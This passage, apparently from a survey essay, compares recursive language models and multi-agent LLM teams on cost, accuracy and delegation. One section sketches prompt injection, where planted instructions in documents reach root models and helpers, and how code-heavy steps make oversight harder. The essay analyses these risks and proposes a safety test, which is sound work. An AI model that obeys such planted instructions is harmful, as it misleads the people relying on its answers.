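Alizadeh and colleagues argue that recursion isn't the main source of the method's success. They run the root model eight times on the same question and keep the runs that give the most common answer. Among these, they select a run using two signs of confidence: how sure the model says it is at each step, and how short its reasoning is. The score is

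(number of tokens) × Σ ln(stated confidence at each step ÷ 100),

which is never positive, and the run closest to zero wins.

With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, this raised the score on CodeQA to 74.1, compared with 59.5 for a single run with sub-calls. But if every remaining run has the same answer, choosing among them can't change the result, so the confidence scores can matter only when two answers tie or when differently worded answers count as the same. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simple voting, as in the million-step puzzle.

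The comparison also gives the new method eight runs and the old one only one. Alizadeh and colleagues treat the time budgets as equal because the runs happen in parallel, but eight runs use roughly eight times as many tokens. When both versions get eight runs, sub-calls still help in four of six comparisons. Their broader point holds for CodeQA with Qwen3-Coder, where the variable and the code raised the score from 20.0 to 53.8 and sub-calls added only six points.

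In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested a recursion depth of two with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. When they read a long text directly, both models found a phrase hidden in it every time. At depth two, DeepSeek found it in only 70% of cases, and the average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one case, DeepSeek listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training, instead of the "magic numbers" in the text.

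On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score rose from zero to 42.1 at depth one and fell to 33.7 at depth two. The zero is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but didn't write them in the required format. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the lists directly, 60.0 at depth one and 55.0 at depth two. Wang ran each test once on 20 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 improved on OOLONG-Pairs with every added level, so the value of deeper recursion seems to depend on how reliably a model can run the loop.

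Another option is to give the helpers more tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes a system in which every helper is a full agent that can read files, run code and start its own helpers. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4 on a broader selection of OOLONG tasks. On the same selection, another group had measured scores of 64.4 for a recursive language model and 71.8 for a coding agent.

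Lumer and Paul attribute the recursive language model's low score partly to its being unable to run code. That doesn't match Zhang and colleagues' design, in which the root model works by running code and only the helpers at depth one can't run it. Lumer and Paul also didn't compare strong and weak helpers within the same system, or measure what their runs cost. Their result shows that a system with capable helpers can do well, but not how much of the gain comes from the helpers.

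### Teaching the root model to split tasks

Most of these tests used models with no special training for the loop. A prompt explained the session and gave a few examples, and the root model had to work out how to divide the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's first attempt at dividing the task strongly affected the final score.

On difficult reasoning problems made up of many connected steps, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model. In mathematics, however, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The overall rate rose to 65.6% when the instructions explained how to split the problems. Under these instructions, the root model had to list the sub-questions, send each one to a helper, check and store the answers, and do no mathematics itself. Similar instructions without the loop lowered GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 28.6%.

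This supports Shah's reply to Wentworth that developers could work out a procedure once and give it to every copy. It also supports Wentworth's concern, because dividing the work without a suitable procedure sometimes made results worse.

Training can replace some of these instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 selected runs by Qwen3-Coder. They focused on the root model's role, since helpers do ordinary question answering. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28% in relative terms, and its runs became more than three times as fast. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when to delegate to new copies of themselves and what to tell those copies. The trained agents could handle tasks larger than their context window and harder than the ones in training.

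In a larger experiment that followed in November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*) trained Qwen3.8-27B on artificial tasks. To create them, Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from eight sets of long-text tasks and worked out a program that could solve each kind. It then invented tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these, prepared answers replaced real helpers, which made training cheaper. The table compares the model's average results on the eight sets before and after training.

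| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Turns by the root model | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Sub-calls | 87.3 | 98.5 |
| Tokens read by the root model | 263,000 | 44,000 |
| Tokens read by helpers | 443,000 | 276,000 |
| Runs with at least one sub-call | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Runs that reached the limit of 40 turns | 32.9% | 1.1% |

Before training, the model didn't delegate in more than half of its runs. After training, it nearly always delegated and used about half as many tokens in total. The score rose by 12.4 points, the 26.9% improvement given in the paper's summary.

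Because the artificial tasks copied the structure of the test tasks, the result shows that a model can learn how to split a familiar kind of task well. It's weaker evidence that the model could find a good way to split an unfamiliar kind. When training used short tasks with a different structure, the average rose by only 2.4 points. An older and weaker model, Qwen3-30B, scored lower in the loop before training (15.3) than it did alone (22.6).

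The same researchers tested whether a fresh worker helps on a long job. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time when given separately, and joined them in chains of four so that solving one revealed the next. If success on each task were independent, the model would finish about 90% of the chains. It finished only 55.2% when one root model did all four tasks in a single history.

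Next, they suggested that the root model solve one task and hand the remaining ones to a new copy with an empty window. The suggestion alone lowered the rate to 47.2%, but training on examples of this handover raised it to 77.5%.

### Do longer windows remove the need?

Models with larger context windows could avoid all this work. A single call has no coordination overhead, and the model can use connections between distant parts of a text that separate helpers would miss. Wang concludes that the delays, costs and failures of recursive language models currently outweigh their benefits for large-scale use, especially since models such as Kimi K2 can read long texts directly. Kimi K2's results on OOLONG support this for prompts of up to 65,000 tokens.

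However, a model can't necessarily use all of a text that fits in its window. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with prompts far shorter than its limit. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier versions, but their scores fell sharply on more complex tasks of the same length.

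Agents with small context windows can also compete with a model that has a large one. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes agents that run on a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B and may each read only 8,000 tokens. It compares them with GPT-5.4, which had a limit of a million tokens and received every document whole. On OOLONG, the agents did worse than GPT-5.4 on shorter documents and about equally well above 40,000 tokens. In a task about finding the most common words in a text, their way of combining partial results lost information as the documents grew.

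Longer windows raise the length at which splitting a task becomes worthwhile, and better models have probably raised it further since the tests with GPT-5, but they are unlikely to remove the need for splitting entirely. The full document collection in BrowseComp-Plus, which Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used in their later tests, contains about 456 million tokens. Even if a window could hold that much, reading all of it for every question would be wasteful when a search and a few calls are enough.

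### What the alignment designs had and this lacks

Recursive language models use pointers, as meta-execution does, but they have almost none of the features that Christiano hoped would make meta-execution secure. His low-bandwidth workers would read at most a few dozen words at a time, so that people could search for dangerous inputs in advance. GPT-5 as a root model has a window of 272,000 tokens, and according to its instructions, each helper can read around 500,000 characters. Even the small-window agents, with 8,000 tokens, have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check.

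Storing the prompt in a variable doesn't keep harmful text away from the root model either. The root model reads the user's question directly and sees the beginning of the prompt before it decides to open anything. It also reads whatever its searches print, so an attacker could put a persuasive instruction next to a likely search term in a document. Helpers are exposed too, since they receive whole slices as plain text, and their replies can pass a bad idea back to the root model.

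Code does much of the reading, which reduces the compute needed but changes what an overseer has to check. A step may be a page of Python that overwrites variables from earlier turns, rather than a short English sentence, which brings back the problem Christiano described with "memory location 1724".

In the standard loop, a worker has no budget to divide among its helpers. Researchers limit the number of turns, but a single turn can still start any number of calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab list runaway costs as an unsolved problem and describe safeguards for recursive language models as highly underexplored.

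These experiments measure whether the final answer is correct, how long it takes and what it costs. None of them tests a safety property. A test closer to Christiano's concern would hide a manipulative passage in one document, count how many helpers followed it, and check whether the root model then passed it on.

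## Teams of language-model agents that hand over files and references

A recursive language model keeps a long prompt in a variable, and most of its helpers answer one question about one slice of text. By contrast, each helper in an agent team is a language model that can search, run programs and write files for many turns before it replies, so its results may be far longer than the instructions it received. Companies now run such teams for customers, and researchers have measured the tokens, time and mistakes that coordination adds.

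### From a question to a cited report

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an account of a team that researches questions on the web. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a run goes like this:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
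2. The lead agent writes a task description for each sub-agent, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. The sub-agents, usually three to five at once, search in separate windows.
4. Each sub-agent returns its findings. For long results, such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that it save a file and return only a short reference.
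5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more sub-agents.
6. A separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources and adds citations.

Much depends on how the lead agent delegates work. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so Anthropic gave the lead agent rough budgets: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

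The lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a group to finish before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole task. A Patchwork user, by contrast, could put an unfinished answer into the next question and carry on.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. But teams also use more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show that dividing the work is better than letting one agent use the same number of tokens.

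Anthropic also says that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% compared with its own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), however, says that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, and often take longer overall because they do so much more computation.

### A script that holds the results

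Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a newer design in which the lead agent, Claude, writes a script that starts the sub-agents. Their results stay in the script's variables, so Claude sees only the final answer.

In the sample script, one sub-agent lists the files in a folder. The script then starts another sub-agent for each file to look for missing login checks, and includes the file's path in that sub-agent's instructions. The path is a pointer, and only the sub-agent that needs the file expands it.

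By default, at most 16 sub-agents run at once, and a run can use no more than 1,000 in total. If each takes two minutes, 1,000 of them need a little over two hours. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) suggests sorting more than 1,000 rows by having a separate agent compare each pair, while the script keeps track of the order. Finding the best of 1,000 rows this way takes 999 comparisons, just within the 1,000-agent limit, but a full merge sort can take almost 9,000.

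The system saves each sub-agent's result so that a stopped run can resume, but it reuses these results less freely than Patchwork did. If a script starts sub-agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a new run reuses A's result and repeats the other three, even if C and D had finished. Repeating C and D wastes work when the tasks are independent, but it is safer when sub-agents edit files, since C may have read something that B was supposed to change.

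### What a reference saves

Suppose five sub-agents each write a 10,000-token report, and another agent needs all five. If the lead agent relays the text, it reads 50,000 tokens and writes them out again, and the receiver reads them too, for a total of 150,000. If the lead agent instead passes on five 20-token file references, the total is about 50,300 tokens, nearly all read by the receiver.

References also prevent copying errors, which Anthropic compares to a game of telephone. Much of a team's text may be repeated. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites a measurement that 86% of the tokens in teams without a hierarchy were duplicates.

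A single agent can make the same saving when it moves data between two programs. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from a document into a customer database. If the agent calls each program directly, the transcript passes through its context window twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. If the agent writes code to do the copying, the transcript stays in a variable. An agent can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows in code and look at only five.

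Agents often connect to outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and many systems load a description of every available tool before the agent starts. Anthropic's best-known figure, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes mainly from letting the agent open only the descriptions it needs. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) tested a similar idea by replacing the separate tools with a single one that runs Python, which reduced the token overhead by 53% on identical tasks. The savings probably depend on how many unused tools an agent would otherwise load, and both approaches need a secure place to run code that a model has written.

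The model never sees what some pointers refer to. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program replaces customers' names and email addresses with labels before the model sees them, and restores the real values when the data reach the database. The model can move the records without reading these details, much as a worker can ask about #1 without opening it.

### What the receiver still needs to know

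A file reference gives a location, but the receiver also has to know what to open and why. In *ReasModel* (2026), a team of agents that builds mathematical models, the agent that produces the files also writes an index of which ones the next agent should read. Another file records where each number came from. If a calculation shows an epidemic peaking on day 47, the agent that writes the report can look up the exact value, the program that produced it and its input data.

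Other teams choose the files for the receiver. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which the agent that checks a proposition receives only the file it needs. In *MarkovSim* (2026), the agent that runs a simulation receives the plan but not the original specification, so every step of the plan must be self-contained. Limiting what the receiver gets keeps its context window small, but if the planner leaves out a condition from the specification, the next agent has no pointer it can use to recover it.

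Cutting too much explanation from a handover can use more tokens than it saves. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares five ways to hand over work. Passing on everything an agent wrote consistently used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. Passing on only the finished product, with no explanation, used about three times as many tokens as other methods because the agents kept talking for more turns, probably because the missing text also contained the signals they used to decide when to stop.

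Writing a good handover takes a capable model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested six models on delegating to sub-agents. The two strongest scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the models in the fast, cheap class scored between 0.42 and 0.45.

### A file that nobody opened

Sending the receiver everything the sender has read doesn't always help either. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a setup at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, where a cheaper model does the work and can ask a stronger one for advice. Cognition found that giving the adviser a full copy of the cheaper model's history usually worked best. But if a question depends on `important_file.py` and the cheaper model has never opened it, that history won't include the file's contents.

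Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice. The cheaper model has read the checkout code, which sends a payment again if the bank doesn't reply within ten seconds. The function that sends the payment is in `important_file.py`, which gives every attempt a new transaction number, so the bank treats the second as another purchase.

The cheaper model sends the adviser its whole history and a question about why customers are paying twice. The history includes the name of the file but not the line about transaction numbers. The adviser's guess is that impatient customers are clicking the button twice, so it recommends disabling the button after the first click. The cheaper model makes the change, which works as intended, but the double charges continue.

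The history contained only an unexpanded pointer to the answer, so copying the whole history did not give the adviser the answer. Yan says that models in the adviser's position often make up theories by default. A better reply would be to tell the asking model to open `important_file.py`, check whether a repeated payment keeps its number, and ask again.

Yan reports a similar problem when agents manage other agents. A manager often assumes that its sub-agents know what it knows, and the sub-agents don't report discoveries that would help the rest of the team unless developers arrange for it.

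### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and reasoning budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra tokens. It tests nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent directs the others and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team combines a lead agent with some direct discussion between the others.

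| Structure | Average turns | Extra turns | Successes per token, compared with one agent | Errors from leaving out an earlier fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none | 100% | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 63% | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 35% | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 32% | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 20% | not given |

Most teams succeeded about as often as one agent, so their low numbers of successes per token are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. The teams may have spent many tokens that the budget didn't count. If so, they had an advantage and still gained nothing on average, with a mean change of −0.3% across all tasks and structures.

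That average hides large differences between tasks. The table compares one agent with the best team for which Kim and colleagues give a score.

| Task | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
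| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The financial questions can be divided among agents, with one reading the news, another reading the company's official filings, and a third assessing the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these one by one and covers each in less depth. In Minecraft, each action changes which actions are possible next. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

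Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and about 157 for ten. It is only a rough guide, because the actual average for three agents ranged from 11 turns in independent teams to 26 in decentralised ones.

Their most widely applicable finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This held up better in statistical checks than their other results, though their full model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it hadn't seen. The software and command-line results are also uncertain, since each comes from only 20 tasks per configuration.

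### Whether teams spread errors or catch them

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, but measured by failed tasks, the increase was only 1.1 to 1.3 times.

The effect on individual mistakes depends on whether an agent checks the work. Teams in which a lead agent or other agents checked it made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer on the financial questions, where numbers are easy to compare. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors. A lead agent also reduced errors from forgotten facts, like the one in the payment example, to 8.3%. But more communication led to new mistakes. The rate of errors from misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

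### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let C be everything the agent can see, Y the correct answer, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

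Unlike an ideal reader, a real model may overlook important parts of C when C is very long. A good summary may then serve it better, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive in such cases. File references also change the argument, because a receiver that knows the file is worth opening can go back from M to C.

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts in succession. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a team that debated 38.0%, and a team that divided the question into parallel parts 34.2%. These results are closer to a tie than the paper's title suggests, and there were exceptions. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in two of the teams, though Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini doesn't follow thinking budgets exactly. The questions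 were also short, so the test provides little evidence about material that doesn't fit in one context window.

### Where dividing the work pays

In later tests with stronger models, the benefit also depended on the task. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, general-purpose teams did worse than one agent on command-line tasks and on writing whole software projects, probably because splitting these tasks separates steps that depend on one another.

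For web research, a team may still add a little accuracy but take longer. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) reports a test on 200 BrowseComp questions in which a system split each question into smaller tasks and gave each task to a team or a single agent.

| Version | Correct | Average time | Median time | Average number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team for each small task | 184 | 58 minutes | 25 minutes | 23.2 |
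| One agent for each small task | 179 | 28 minutes | 18 minutes | 6.1 |
| Teams, with all the splitting done at the start | 181 | 68 minutes | 30 minutes | 24.8 |

The teams answered five more questions correctly, which could be due to chance, and took twice as long on average. Splitting everything at the start was even slower, which is consistent with the argument for lazy evaluation.

Adding agents eventually makes each one less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising with team size. Some coding agents delegate very little. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that the peak number of sub-agents OpenAI's Codex had working at once averaged between 1.2 and 3, depending on the tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study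 of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends using a single agent until there is a clear need to explore many directions at once.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. They had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, which kept the others from choosing the same task.

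This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents had to get the compiler to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one, so that each agent had different files to test and different bugs to fix.

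The agents in this project read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, about one for every 14 they read. Each of the nearly 2,000 sessions began with an empty context window, and the agents spent significant time orienting themselves, so Carlini had them keep detailed notes on the current state of the work.

How work is divided among agents also matters. Anthropic tried a software team with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing, and found that they used more tokens on coordination than on the actual work. It recommends giving tasks that depend on the same information to one agent, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

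Reviewing is an exception, because a reviewer can judge the result without knowing how it was produced. At Cognition, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan reports that this works best when the reviewer starts with only the changes, without Devin's history, and opens other files as needed. Devin then has to decide which of the reported bugs to fix, since only Devin has seen the user's request.
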